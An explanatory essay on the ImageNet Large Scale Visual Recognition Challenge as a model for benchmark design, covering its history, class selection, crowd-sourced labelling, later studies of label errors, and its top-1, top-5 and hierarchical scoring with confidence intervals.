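# The ImageNet Challenge as a Model for Benchmark Design

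## What the ImageNet challenge was and why it is held up as a model

The ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) was an annual competition in computer vision, the field concerned with getting programs to interpret images. It ran from 2010 to 2017. Research teams wrote programs that named the object in a photograph, choosing from a fixed list of 1,000 names, and the organisers scored every entry on the same photographs and published a ranking. The best entry got 28% of the photographs wrong in 2010 and 2.25% wrong in 2017, with five guesses allowed for each photograph. Researchers who design tests for newer AI systems often cite the challenge as a model of a successful benchmark.

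### The task, on one photograph

Image classification is the task of naming what a photograph shows. When the organisers closed the competition, Park, Liu and colleagues (2017) explained the task in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* with a photograph of a steel drum. The program receives only the image and must choose from 1,000 categories, called classes. These include "steel drum" but not "musical instrument". The photograph's ground-truth label, the class the organisers recorded as correct, is "steel drum".

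Suppose the program's first guess is "drum", which is a separate class, and its second is "steel drum", the correct label. This photograph counts as a mistake in top-1 error, the share of images on which the first guess is not the ground-truth label, but not in top-5 error, the share on which none of five guesses is. The challenge ranked teams by top-5 error.

Programs of this kind learn from examples, and the organisers of the first competition provided 1.2 million labelled images for training (ImageNet, 2010). Teams could check their progress on 50,000 labelled validation images. The final score came from a test set whose labels the organisers kept to themselves. It had 150,000 images in 2010 and 100,000 from 2012 on. Keeping the test set separate matters because a program can memorise the images it learned from, so its score on those is a poor guide to how it will do on others.

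### The four parts of a benchmark

A benchmark is a shared task with fixed data, a scoring rule and a public ranking. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, who study benchmarks as philosophers of science, break it into four components. The challenge had all of them:

- **A learning problem**, which specifies what the program must predict. Here a photograph goes in and names from the list of 1,000 classes come out.
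- **A standardized dataset**, which the organisers split into images for learning and images for evaluation.
- **An evaluation metric**, which turns answers into a number. Each test image scores 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error, and the average over all test images is the program's error rate.
- **A public leaderboard**, which ranks the programs by that number.

Many benchmarks with the same four parts are now rarely recommended as models. Freiesleben and Zezulka give the example of MNIST, a 1998 collection of small grayscale images of handwritten digits that a program must identify as 0 to 9. Researchers tested methods on it for years, but they now regard it as too easy because current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. The four parts are therefore only the minimum, and the ImageNet challenge's reputation must rest on the choices its organisers made for each part, or on circumstances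 outside the design.

*How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) also defines a benchmark socially, as a framework that a community shares and whose top scorers count as the state of the art. On this view, a dataset and a metric that nobody competes over would hardly be a benchmark.

### Where the format came from

The format is much older than ImageNet, and it began as an answer to a funding problem. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, whose research DARPA (the US Defense Department's research agency) strongly supported, gave a group of students one summer to build "a significant portion of a visual system". Researchers made many promises of that size and came nowhere near keeping them. John Pierce, who had managed the teams that invented the transistor, wrote of the typical project: "The work has been an experience, not an experiment." The linguist Mark Liberman quotes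 Pierce in *Language resources, intelligence, and community* (2018) to explain why American funders had largely given up on the field before the mid-1980s.

Funding for speech and language research came back when Charles Wayne, a programme manager at DARPA, enlisted the National Institute of Standards and Technology to create shared datasets and judged the programme by results on them. Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, think that no other sort of programme could have won funding in America at the time. One of the datasets from that period was TIMIT, a set of 6,300 recorded utterances from 630 speakers, which was released as a prototype on CD-ROM in December 1988. TIMIT was already divided into training and test data, as later benchmarks are.

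By the late 1980s DARPA had made this its standard way of working, which Liberman later named the Common Task Framework. The statistician David Donoho listed its parts in 2017: a public training dataset in which each observation has a label, a group of competitors trying to infer a prediction rule from it, and a referee who runs each rule against hidden test data and reports the score automatically. Liberman adds that participants had to explain their methods to the sponsor and to one another when the results came out. Some researchers disliked the arrangement, and one complaint was that it felt like being back in first grade. But the scoring software was public, and people who had objected to two tests a year were soon using it to test themselves every hour.

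Liberman concludes from thirty years' experience that error rates fall by a fixed percentage each year, towards a floor that depends on the task and data quality, and that most progress comes from many small improvements. The ImageNet challenge fits this pattern only in part, because a single entry in 2012, the neural network AlexNet, had an error rate about ten percentage points lower than the previous year's best.

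The framework reached object recognition through PASCAL VOC (Visual Object Classes), a competition that began in 2005. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014), the organisers' own account of their competition, credits PASCAL VOC with setting the precedent and inspiring many of their design choices. Both combined a public dataset with an annual contest and a workshop, but PASCAL VOC was much smaller, with 20 classes and, in its 2010 edition, 19,737 images. The first ImageNet challenge had 1,000 classes and about seventy times as many images (1,461,406).

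The ImageNet challenge began in 2010 as a "taster competition" alongside that year's PASCAL VOC, and the organisers presented the results at the PASCAL workshop in Crete. Li (2010) wrote in *Announcing the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC2010)*, sent to the ImageNet mailing list that April, that the challenge's 1,000 classes would complement PASCAL's 20. Fei-Fei Li, then an assistant professor at Stanford, organised the first edition with Jia Deng and Alex Berg.

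### The collection and the competition

The name "ImageNet" refers to both a collection of labelled photographs and the challenge based on it. Deng, Li and colleagues presented the collection at a computer vision conference in 2009. They took its categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups synonyms and arranges the groups in a hierarchy, so that "chair" sits under "furniture". By August 2014, the collection had grown to 14,197,122 images under 21,841 WordNet concepts, an average of 650 each, according to Russakovsky and colleagues.

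The challenge used a small part of the ImageNet collection. Its organisers chose a fixed set of 1,000 concepts as the classes, took the training images from the collection, and gathered new photographs for the test. The 2012 edition, which became the standard one, has 1,431,167 images in all.

People often confuse the ImageNet collection with the ImageNet challenge. According to the *Datasets* chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*, a textbook by Solon Barocas, Moritz Hardt and Arvind Narayanan, practitioners who say "ImageNet" typically mean the classification data from the 2012 challenge. *understanding benchmarks and motivating evaluations*, an introduction on the forum LessWrong, describes ImageNet as a 2009 dataset of 1.2 million images in 1,000 categories, which combines the collection's date with the challenge's numbers. The distinction matters to anyone who wants to copy the design,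 because only the challenge was a benchmark, and the collection had no official test set or ranking.

The competition also covered more than naming objects. The organisers added tasks as they went:

| First year | Task | What a program had to return | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Image classification | Up to five class names for the photograph | 1,000 |
| 2011 | Single-object localization | Class names, each with a box around one instance of the object | 1,000 |
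| 2013 | Object detection | A class name and a box for every instance of every listed object | 200 |
| 2015 | Object detection from video | The same, for the frames of a video clip | 30 |

The benchmark that people now hold up as a model was a fairly small contest for its first three years. Berg, Li and Deng (2010), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2010*, counted 35 submissions from 11 teams in the first year. Park and colleagues counted 15 entries in 2011, 29 in 2012, 172 in 2016 and 115 in the final year. The organisers described a workshop on 26 July 2017 as the last of the competitions (ImageNet, 2017), and on the same day they passed the tasks on to Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning contests.

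### Who recommends it, and on what grounds

Recommendations of the challenge nearly always concern its classification task, and they rest on rather different arguments.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist, makes the historical case for ImageNet in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. Hardt accepts the standard complaints about benchmarks, including narrow research goals, gaming and poor transfer to the real world, but thinks they have to be weighed against the historical record. The ImageNet benchmark was central to the advances in image classification with deep neural networks, and it went on supporting better models for nearly a decade under heavy competitive pressure. Hardt thinks its lasting product was the ranking of models, which holds up on other datasets when the accuracy figures do not. Hardt also writes that "Benchmarks are the mistake that made machine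 learning," and that it was mostly luck that the field got away with not understanding them.

The ImageNet challenge ran in the same decade that processors for training neural networks became cheaper and faster, and there was only one such challenge, so the record alone cannot separate the effect of its design from the effect of its timing. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside also point out in *Devising ML Metrics*, the Center for AI Safety's 2022 guide for people who build benchmarks, that the benchmarks researchers already use most are the most likely to attract more use. Some of ImageNet's dominance may have come simply from its existing popularity.

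Hendrycks and Woodside nonetheless make the most direct recommendation to copy ImageNet. They argue that successful benchmarks have stood the test of time and that designers should emulate them as far as possible, even in features whose purpose nobody can explain. Their example is ImageNet's large number of categories, which turned out to make scores harder to game, though this became clear only about a decade after the organisers drew up the list. They report no experiment to support this. A possible reason, based on a principle elsewhere in their guide, is that a test with many independent sources of variation leaves less room for a trick that exploits one peculiarity of the data.

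Several of the guide's other recommendations also describe the challenge well:

- The test set should be big enough to detect a 1% improvement reliably, which usually takes at least a few thousand examples. The challenge had 100,000 or more.
- Performance should start low, so that researchers see room for progress. In 2010 the organisers' baseline program had a top-5 error of 80%, and the winner 28%.
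- Entry should be easy. Li's team released a baseline algorithm and ready-made numerical descriptions of every image, so that a group could take part without building everything itself.
- The data should not change often. The classification data stayed the same from 2012 to 2017.

ImageNet fits the list well, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because Hendrycks and Woodside presumably had ImageNet in mind when they wrote the list. Advice to copy a success wholesale also gives no way to tell which of its features were essential.

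ImageNet is also praised for making results comparable. *Understanding benchmarks and motivating evaluations* uses MNIST and ImageNet as examples of trustworthy measurement, arguing that if one team reported 95% accuracy and another 98%, everyone knew exactly what the numbers meant because both had used the same data. This is true of the comparison between the two teams, but too strong for the scores themselves, which change considerably when the photographs change. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude more narrowly that the challenge can track progress in image classification as long as its results are used to rank models.

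Other projects have used ImageNet's name as a recommendation. *Where have we been?* (Li and Deng, 2017) lists some that present themselves as "the ImageNet of" another subject, among them SpaceNet, ShapeNet, MusicNet and a Medical ImageNet. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* objects to applying the same pattern to safety, because benchmarking developed as a way of maximising capability, whereas a safety benchmark has to measure how well developers have reduced a risk. An ImageNet-style ranking instead rewards the program that does a task best.

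Anyone who sets out to copy the challenge therefore has to decide which of its features did the work. The main candidates are these:

- The organisers fixed a list of 1,000 classes and gave each photograph exactly one ground-truth label.
- They let a program give five answers and counted it right if any one of them matched.
- They kept the test labels secret, limited how often a team could submit, and brought everyone together once a year to hear how the winners had done it.

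The main evidence for these choices is that error rates fell during the challenge. Comparing the models' accuracy with that of humans, and testing the same models on newly collected photographs, helps show how much that fall means. The design is harder to apply to models that write text or produce images, because they do not pick from a list of answers and their developers often cannot tell whether the training data included the test.

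## How the task was defined: a thousand classes and one label per image

The challenge asked for the name of the object in a photograph, so the organisers needed a list of permitted names, a supply of photographs and a correct name for each one. They took almost the whole procedure from the ImageNet collection, which was meant to illustrate most English nouns with clean photographs. A picture filed under "desk" can also show a computer mouse without harming such a collection, but this causes problems in a test with one correct answer per picture. Many of the faults that researchers later found in the challenge's labels come from this difference.

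### Choosing the classes

WordNet sorts words by meaning, so "crane" the bird and "crane" the machine are separate concepts, and the challenge has a class for each. WordNet also arranges concepts in a hierarchy, in which a husky is a dog and a dog is a mammal. If the challenge had classes for both "dog" and "husky", a photograph of a husky would have two correct labels. Russakovsky and colleagues avoided this by choosing the 1,000 classes so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy.

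No class may sit above another in WordNet, but WordNet does not always match ordinary speech. "Drum" and "steel drum" can both be classes because neither sits above the other, although most people would call a steel drum a drum.

In 2010 the organisers chose the classes by drawing concepts at random from those ImageNet then covered and removing the more obscure ones by hand. In 2011 they changed 321 classes to suit the new localization task, dropping some that have no clear edges to draw a box around, such as "New Zealand beach". In 2012 they replaced 90 classes with dog breeds, bringing the number of breeds to 120, to test whether programs could tell very similar things apart. The list has not changed since, and 639 of its 1,000 classes appeared in all five challenges from 2010 to 2014.

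Dogs therefore take up a large part of the test. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2020) sorts the classes into 11 broad groups, with 130 classes in the group for dogs and 63 in the group for all food, plants and fungi. Every class has the same number of test images, so dogs account for 13% of a program's score. In *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) wonder whether this reflects human experience in general or only that of dog owners, and they doubt that "iPod" was a durable choice of class. The organisers wanted the breeds for their difficulty, though, and a list closer to everyday life would probably have made an easier test.

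### Collecting the photographs

For each concept, the ImageNet team sent WordNet's synonyms to several image search engines. Each query returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures, so the team added more queries. WordNet defines a whippet as a small slender dog of greyhound type, for example, so the team also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". It repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, using WordNets in those languages. *ImageNet* (Deng, Dong and colleagues, 2009) reports an average of more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept. It gives the accuracy of image search at the time as around 10%, so most of the candidates were wrong.

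Each picture thus had a label from the start, which was the concept the team had searched for. The remaining step was to remove the pictures that did not match their labels. No one ever looked at a picture and chose which of the 1,000 classes described it best.

The 2012 training set contains 1,281,167 images from ImageNet, with between 732 and 1,300 per class. The organisers gathered new photographs by the same method and split them at random into 50,000 validation images (50 per class) and 100,000 test images (100 per class).

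The same search method did not always return the same kinds of images, because the new searches were run up to three years after the original ones. Kisel and colleagues found that the training images for "canoe" mostly show canoes, while all 50 validation images show kayaks, which have no class of their own. For "planetarium", 34 of the 50 validation images show a single building in Buenos Aires. A program can therefore learn "canoe" correctly from the training images and still do badly on the validation images, or do well on "planetarium" by learning to recognize one building.

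The team also removed duplicate pictures within each concept but not between concepts. As a result, 797 validation images are identical, pixel for pixel, to a training image with a different label. A simple file comparison would have caught them. A program that perfectly memorized its training images would get all of these wrong. When Kisel and colleagues left them out, the accuracy of EfficientNetV2, a widely used model, rose from 85.56% to 86.51%, which is a fairly large effect.

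### How the crowd voted

The team hired people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to check the candidate pictures. Each worker saw the definition of one concept, a link to its Wikipedia article and a set of candidates, and picked out every picture that contained an object of that kind. The team wanted variety, so it encouraged workers to accept pictures with partly hidden objects or cluttered scenes.

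Workers make mistakes, and they disagree more about some concepts than others. Deng and colleagues therefore let the number of votes depend on the concept:

1. They drew a random sample of the candidates for a concept and had at least 10 people vote on each picture in it.
2. From these votes they worked out a confidence table, which gives the probability that a picture is a good one after any given combination of yes and no votes.
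3. For the remaining candidates, they went on collecting votes on each picture until the probability in the table reached a threshold that they had set in advance.

Here are some of the entries in the tables for "cat" and "Burmese cat":

| Votes so far | Probability that it is a cat | Probability that it is a Burmese cat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 yes, 0 no | 97% | 83% |
| 3 yes, 0 no | 99% | 90% |
| 2 yes, 1 no | 85% | 68% |
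| 0 yes, 2 no | 2% | 12% |

With a threshold of 95%, for example, two yes votes would be enough to accept an image as a cat, but three would not be enough for a Burmese cat. This makes good use of a limited budget because the extra votes go to the difficult concepts.

The table can only measure agreement. If most people mistake one animal for another, it will show high confidence in the wrong answer. Kisel and colleagues argue that this is true of crowd work in general, since a majority vote cannot detect correlated errors.

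Voting probably also affected which photographs were included. In *What Makes ImageNet Look Unlike LAION*, Shirali and Hardt (2025) compared ImageNet with LAION, a dataset whose makers selected pictures by their captions. They conclude that selecting pictures by looking at them introduces a bias, which helps to explain why ImageNet photographs tend to be stereotypical and overly simple views of their subject. This bias would have made the labels more reliable but the photographs less like the ones people ordinarily take.

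### How many of the labels are wrong

In two checks, 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled. For the collection, an independent group reviewed the images for 80 randomly chosen concepts at each level of the mammal and vehicle hierarchies. For the challenge, the organisers reviewed 1,500 of the test images themselves and found 5 errors.

Later estimates are much less favourable. They all cover the validation set because the test labels are secret, but the two sets are a random split of the same photographs, so they should be about equally good.

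Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, used a trained neural network to find suspicious labels. They estimated from its predictions how often each class is confused with each other class, and flagged the 5,440 of the 50,000 images whose recorded labels looked least likely. Five Mechanical Turk workers looked at each flagged image and said whether they saw the recorded class, the class the algorithm suggested, both or neither.

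Northcutt and colleagues kept the recorded label if at least three of the five workers chose it, and otherwise counted an error. They counted 2,916 errors, or 5.83% of the validation set. These are not all mistakes of the same kind:

- In 1,428 cases a majority preferred the algorithm's suggestion.
- In 293 cases a majority saw neither class.
- In 597 cases a majority saw both, so the recorded label was right but incomplete.
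- In 598 cases there was no majority for anything.

Only the first two groups, 3.4% of the validation set, have a label that most of the workers rejected. But nobody checked the 44,560 images the algorithm did not flag, so 5.83% is a lower bound on errors of all four kinds. Kisel and colleagues report the study's estimate as about 20%, which cannot be right because the workers examined only 10.9% of the images.

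Tsipras and colleagues took 10 images at random from each class, 10,000 in all. For each image, they combined the recorded label with the top five predictions from each of ten models, which gave about 14 plausible labels per image. They then repeated the original procedure, asking nine workers whether the image contained an object of a given class, one class at a time. For 150 images, no worker saw the recorded class. For nearly 40% of the images, workers chose some other label at least as often as the recorded one.

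In a second stage, Tsipras and colleagues took the 6,761 images that still had a serious alternative to the recorded label, showed new workers the likely labels side by side, and asked them to label each object and say which was the main one. They found that 2,156 of the 10,000 images contain objects from two or more classes. In 650 of those, most workers named a different main object from the recorded one. Typical examples are photographs labeled "pickelhaube", a spiked helmet, in which workers thought the main object was the military uniform underneath it.

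The most thorough check so far is a new labelling of the entire validation set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, trained seven annotators and gave them related classes in groups. Before labelling anything, the annotators studied the images in each class and wrote down what the class actually contained. They then drew a box around every object from the 1,000 classes that stood out at first sight. Comparing their labels with the original ones gives this picture:

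| What the new labels show | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One class fits, and it is the recorded one | 28,685 | 57.4% |
| One class fits, but it is a different one | 2,763 | 5.5% |
| Several classes fit, including the recorded one | 15,279 | 30.6% |
| Several classes fit, but not the recorded one | 1,387 | 2.8% |
| No class on the list fits | 1,886 | 3.8% |

The recorded label is wrong for about 12% of the images. Perhaps more strikingly, only 57% (first row) fit the task as the organisers defined it, with one correct class that matches the recorded label.

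The share of images with several classes depends a lot on how closely annotators look. Volkov and colleagues at first asked annotators to label every visible object, but gave this up when they began labeling things a few dozen pixels wide that they could identify only from context. The team found several classes in 33.3% of the images, compared with 11.0% to 21.6% in four earlier studies. The new labels are also imperfect, since the annotators were not experts on animals and the team is still reviewing the images a second time.

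An earlier stage of the same project gives some idea of how often careful annotators make errors. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) rechecked difficult images for which the answers of the language model GPT-4o differed from their new labels. In about half of these cases, their annotators accepted the model's answer or added it to their own.

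Labels for wild animals are the least reliable. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that ecologists helped check 13,450 validation images from 269 classes, most of them wild animals. Overall, 12% of the labels were wrong, and in some classes more than 90% were. Kisel and colleagues got similar results when they hired an expert to check four classes from the weasel family. The expert confirmed 68% of the labels for "mink", 44% for "weasel", 32% for "polecat" and 2% for "black-footed ferret", or one photograph out of 50. Most of the other photographs labeled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, which are not among the thousand classes.

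### Why the estimates differ so much

If 5.83% of the test labels were wrong in the sense that Northcutt and colleagues used, the organisers' sample of 1,500 should have contained about 87 errors. The organisers found 5, and chance in the sampling cannot explain a difference that large.

Most of the gap comes from the question the original workers had to answer, which was whether a photograph contained an object of a given class. A photograph can easily pass that check even when the class describes it poorly. Kisel and colleagues show a validation image labelled "computer mouse" in which objects from at least 11 other classes are visible, including a keyboard, a monitor, a printer and a desk. The label is correct by the organisers' standard because the picture contains a mouse, but it would be very odd to expect a program to pick the mouse over the other objects.

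The question was also a leading one. Workers saw one class at a time and did not know the other 999, so they could not tell how fine a distinction they had to make. The list has 24 breeds of terrier, and someone who sees a terrier and the name of one breed is likely to say yes. In the experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, workers often accepted several classes, sometimes as many as ten, for a photograph in which they saw only one object. When they saw the candidate labels together and had to choose, they picked far fewer. This is good evidence that doubtful labels got through more because of how the question was asked than because workers were careless.

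The 40% figure is not an error rate, however. Workers who cannot tell two terriers apart will vote for both, and the recorded label may still be correct because the search engine found the picture on a page that named the breed. Tsipras and colleagues found several pairs of classes that workers confuse but models separate well, which suggests that the search results for those pairs were mostly accurate. For other pairs, the best models scored below 40%, and none did much better than chance at telling the two classes apart.

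Lack of expert knowledge accounts for some of the rest. About 40 of the 50 validation images labelled "black-footed ferret" show domestic ferrets, and a checker who knows little about ferrets would probably miss the error. The original vote could not correct for this, and neither could the organisers' own review unless a zoologist took part.

Together, the studies suggest that the organisers' figure is about right as a measure of whether the photograph contains the named object, or something most people would take for it. The figure gives little information about whether the label is the best or only answer, and a program's score depends on that.

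### Classes that overlap

Some of the difficulty lies in the list itself. Kisel and colleagues grouped together the classes on which a strong model made the most errors, went through the groups by hand, and ended up with 151 problem classes in 48 groups. They sort the problems into four types:

- **One class is a special case of another.** An Indian or African elephant with tusks is also a "tusker", and every "bathtub" is a "tub".
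- **One class is a part of another.** A "space bar" belongs to a "computer keyboard", and nearly every "sports car" has a "car wheel".
- **Two classes are the same thing to most people.** The list has both "laptop" and "notebook", and both "sunglasses" and "sunglass".
- **Two classes usually appear together.** Photographs of an "anemone fish" tend to include a "sea anemone", and a "microphone" is often on a "stage".

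OpenCLIP, a model that matches images to class names, correctly classified 73.5% of the validation images in these 151 classes and 86.6% in the others.

The rule against ancestors could not prevent any of this, because it excluded only pairs that WordNet connects directly, and WordNet does not record that elephants have tusks or that keyboards have space bars.

In other cases, the rule would have worked if the photographs had matched the definitions. WordNet defines a "sunglass" as a convex lens that focuses the sun's rays to start a fire, which is different from a pair of sunglasses. But image searches for the word mostly return sunglasses, and the workers accepted them, so the two classes now show the same thing. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020), an earlier attempt to correct the validation labels, lists this pair, along with "laptop" and "notebook", among those that nobody can tell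 apart in the photographs.

WordNet has two entries for "tiger cat": a domestic cat with a striped coat, which is the one on the challenge's list, and a wild cat of Central and South America. The challenge also has a class for tabby cats, whose WordNet definition overlaps with that of the striped cat, and a class for tigers. The pictures under "tiger cat" include all four animals. OpenCLIP identified 57.2% of the training images in this class as tabbies, 23.8% as tigers and only 6.9% as tiger cats. Some of these answers will be the model's mistakes, but it recognised 99.2% of the images in the actual tiger class, so the images it identified as tigers probably do show tigers. Telling a house cat from a tiger does not require an expert, so the tigers probably got past the vote because nobody had asked the workers whether the animal was a tiger.

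### What this did to the benchmark

Mostly simple choices made the task clear. The organisers fixed the list of classes, recorded one label per image and gave every class the same number of test images, so anyone could compute a score without exercising judgement, and scores from 2012 on are comparable across years. Recording every valid label for 1,000 classes would have been far more expensive. The organisers would also have had to decide which objects are big enough to count, a question Volkov and colleagues still found difficult in 2026.

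The rule that each photograph has exactly one correct answer was clear in principle but not in practice. No class could be an ancestor of another in WordNet, which made the classes look mutually exclusive, and the estimated label accuracy of 99.7% made the labels look nearly perfect. The organisers knew that some photographs contained several objects, and partly for that reason they allowed five guesses per image. This helps when a photograph shows both a keyboard and a mouse, but it also means a program that confuses two breeds of terrier can be marked correct.

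Wrong labels seem to have done little damage to comparisons between programs while the programs were still making many errors. When Northcutt and colleagues removed or corrected the faulty labels they had found, the ranking of the models did not change. But on the images whose labels they had corrected, larger models such as NASNet agreed with the original wrong labels more often than a small model, ResNet-18, and with the corrected labels less often. The larger models had learned the systematic mistakes in the data. If the share of mislabeled images rose by 6 percentage points, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

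Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in photographs such as those of spiked helmets. Models tended to give the recorded label even where most people would have named another object, and did so much more often than if they had picked a visible object at random. They must have learned some regularity of the dataset that people do not notice, for example that uniforms are common in pictures from the "pickelhaube" class but spiked helmets are rare in pictures from the uniform class. Using such a regularity raises the score but would not help with photographs from outside the dataset.

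These faults matter more as the best programs approach the error rate of the labels. When the winning entry in 2010 got 28% of the photographs wrong, a few per cent of bad labels hardly affected the result. By 2017 the winner's error was 2.25% with five guesses, less than the share of validation photographs that contain no object from the list.

Correcting the labels would break the comparison with earlier results, and researchers have not agreed on a corrected version. Kisel and colleagues compared four earlier attempts and found that only 33% of the validation images had the same label in every study that had reviewed them. Volkov and colleagues had trained annotators and a prior analysis of the faults, but they still had to revise their guidelines and class definitions repeatedly as they worked. They now think that nobody can label a dataset of this size properly in a single pass. Most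 researchers still report results on the 2012 labels.

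## How answers were scored: top-1 and top-5 error

A photograph may show both a strawberry and an apple, but the challenge recorded only one label for it. If that label is "strawberry", a program that answers "apple" is marked wrong even though its answer is correct for the picture, and nothing in the picture indicates which fruit the organisers recorded. Russakovsky and colleagues use this example to explain why the organisers ranked entries by top-5 error, which allows a program five guesses.

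Instead of allowing five guesses per image, the organisers could have recorded every object in every image. With 1,000 classes and 150,000 validation and test images, that could have meant answering 150 million yes-or-no questions instead of 150,000. Allowing extra guesses required no extra labelling. In the rules for the first competition, ImageNet (2010) wrote the scoring formula for any number of ground-truth labels per image but specified one label for "this initial version". The organisers never added a second label to the classification images.

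### Both errors on five images

For image i, call the ground-truth label Cᵢ and the program's answers cᵢ₁ to cᵢ₅, in order of confidence. Let d(c, C) be 0 if the answer and the label are the same class and 1 if they are not. The top-5 error over N images is

error = (1/N) × Σᵢ minⱼ d(cᵢⱼ, Cᵢ)

The minimum picks out the best of the five answers, so an image contributes 0 if any answer is right and 1 if all five are wrong. For top-1 error, only d(cᵢ₁, Cᵢ) counts. Here are five invented images:

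| Recorded label | The program's answers, most confident first | Top-1 | Top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| red fox | red fox, kit fox, grey fox, coyote, Arctic fox | 0 | 0 |
| strawberry | Granny Smith, strawberry, orange, lemon, banana | 1 | 0 |
| box turtle | terrapin, mud turtle, box turtle, loggerhead, leatherback turtle | 1 | 0 |
| computer mouse | desk, monitor, computer keyboard, laptop, space bar | 1 | 1 |
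| steel drum | steel drum, drum, gong, maraca, marimba | 0 | 0 |
| **Average** | | **60%** | **20%** |

The organisers allowed five guesses with cases like the strawberry photograph in mind. The program got the same credit on the turtle photograph for listing every kind of turtle it knew. Its list for the computer mouse photograph may be the most accurate description of the five, if all the listed objects are on the desk, but it counts as an error under both measures.

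Random guessing gives a top-1 error of 99.9% and a top-5 error of 99.5%, because one guess has one chance in 1,000 of being right and five different guesses have five in 1,000. Always giving the same five classes also gives a top-5 error of 99.5%, because every class has the same number of test images. In 2010 the winner had a top-1 error of 47% and the organisers' baseline program 91%, according to Berg and colleagues. The weakest entry that year had a top-5 error of 98.8%, hardly better than guessing.

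### Hierarchical error, and why the organisers dropped it

Top-1 and top-5 error count all wrong answers equally. For the first two years, the organisers also used a third measure, hierarchical error, because they considered confusing two breeds of dog less harmful than confusing a dog with a container ship.

The measure comes from the WordNet hierarchy. Any two classes have a lowest common ancestor, the most specific concept that covers both. Its height is the length of the longest path from that concept down to one with nothing beneath it. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong one scores the height of the lowest common ancestor of the answer and the label. As with top-5 error, only the lowest of the five scores counted.

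In *What does classifying more than 10,000 image categories tell us?*, Deng, Berg and colleagues (2010) assign a hierarchical cost of 6 to mistaking a sailboat for any kind of aircraft, because the lowest concept that covers both is "craft", at height 6. One of their programs labelled a whipsnake as a sundial, an error with a cost of 16. When they had it minimise the expected hierarchical cost instead of the chance of error, it labelled the whipsnake as a "ribbon snake", with a cost of 3. That label is still wrong, but it is much more useful to someone searching for pictures of snakes.

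Some of these distances are odd. Deng and colleagues point out that tuna the food and tuna the fish are far apart because one is under "food" and the other under "fish".

Russakovsky and colleagues report that top-1, top-5 and hierarchical error all ranked the entries in the same order. From 2012 they therefore used only top-5 error, which was the simplest and, in their view, the best suited to the data. The 2011 rules still included two versions of the error (ImageNet, 2011), while the 2012 results have a single column headed "Error (5 guesses)" (ImageNet, 2012).

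The claim that the two measures ranked the teams identically is slightly too strong. In the 2010 results on the ImageNet website, the University of Tokyo is ahead of the University of California, Irvine on top-5 error (44.6% against 46.6%) but behind it on hierarchical error (3.65 against 3.63). Berg and colleagues accurately described the two orders at the time as "almost the same".

The 2010 figures also suggest that the two rankings agreed so well because both depended mostly on how many mistakes an entry made. That number varied widely, with top-5 error ranging from 28% to 99%. The severity of the mistakes varied much less. Dividing an entry's hierarchical error by its top-5 error gives the average severity of its mistakes, which was 7.5 for the winner, 8.5 for the baseline and 10.5 for the weakest entry.

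Tuning for the hierarchy did not help much either. The winning team, NEC-UIUC, submitted one file optimised for top-5 error and another for hierarchical error. The second lowered hierarchical error from 2.114 to 2.111 but contained one or two more top-5 mistakes in 150,000 images.

So dropping the measure did little harm to the ranking of entries, but it may have had more effect on what researchers worked on afterwards. *Making Better Mistakes* (2019) concludes that interest in the severity of mistakes had "nearly vanished" since the arrival of deep learning. It also shows that fairly simple changes to training can make mistakes less severe, though this has to be balanced carefully against top-1 accuracy. The organisers dropped the measure in the same year that deep learning came to dominate the challenge, so it is hard to say how much the scoring change contributed to the loss of interest.

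A revived version of such a measure can mislead if it averages only over mistakes. *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes* (2021) found that some models lowered the average severity of their mistakes largely by making many additional mild ones. The challenge's version avoided this problem because it averaged over all images and scored correct answers as 0, so an extra mild mistake always made the score worse.

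### How precise the scores are

Russakovsky and colleagues used a method called the bootstrap to determine how large a difference between two entries was statistically significant. From the N test images, they drew N at random with replacement, so some images appeared more than once and others not at all, and computed an entry's error on that sample. They repeated this at least 20,000 times. To get a 99.9% confidence interval, they discarded the lowest 0.05% and the highest 0.05% of the results and reported the range of the rest.

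GoogLeNet, the neural network that won in 2014, had a top-5 error of 6.66%, with an interval from 6.40% to 6.92%. This is easy to check by hand. Each image is either right or wrong, so the number of errors behaves like the number of heads in 100,000 tosses of a biased coin. The standard deviation of the measured error rate p is then

√(p(1 − p)/N) = √(0.0666 × 0.9334 / 100,000) ≈ 0.00079

or 0.079 percentage points. In a normal distribution, 99.9% of results lie within 3.29 standard deviations of the mean, and 3.29 × 0.079 is 0.26. Subtracting this from 6.66 and adding it gives 6.40 and 6.92.

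The runner-up in 2014, VGG, had an error of 7.32% and an interval from 7.05% to 7.60%, which does not overlap the winner's. The intervals of the winner and runner-up did not overlap in 2012 or 2013 either. Further down the 2014 ranking, MSRA (8.06%) and AHoward (8.11%) were only 50 errors apart on 100,000 test images, and their intervals overlap almost entirely. A different draw of test images could easily have reversed their order.

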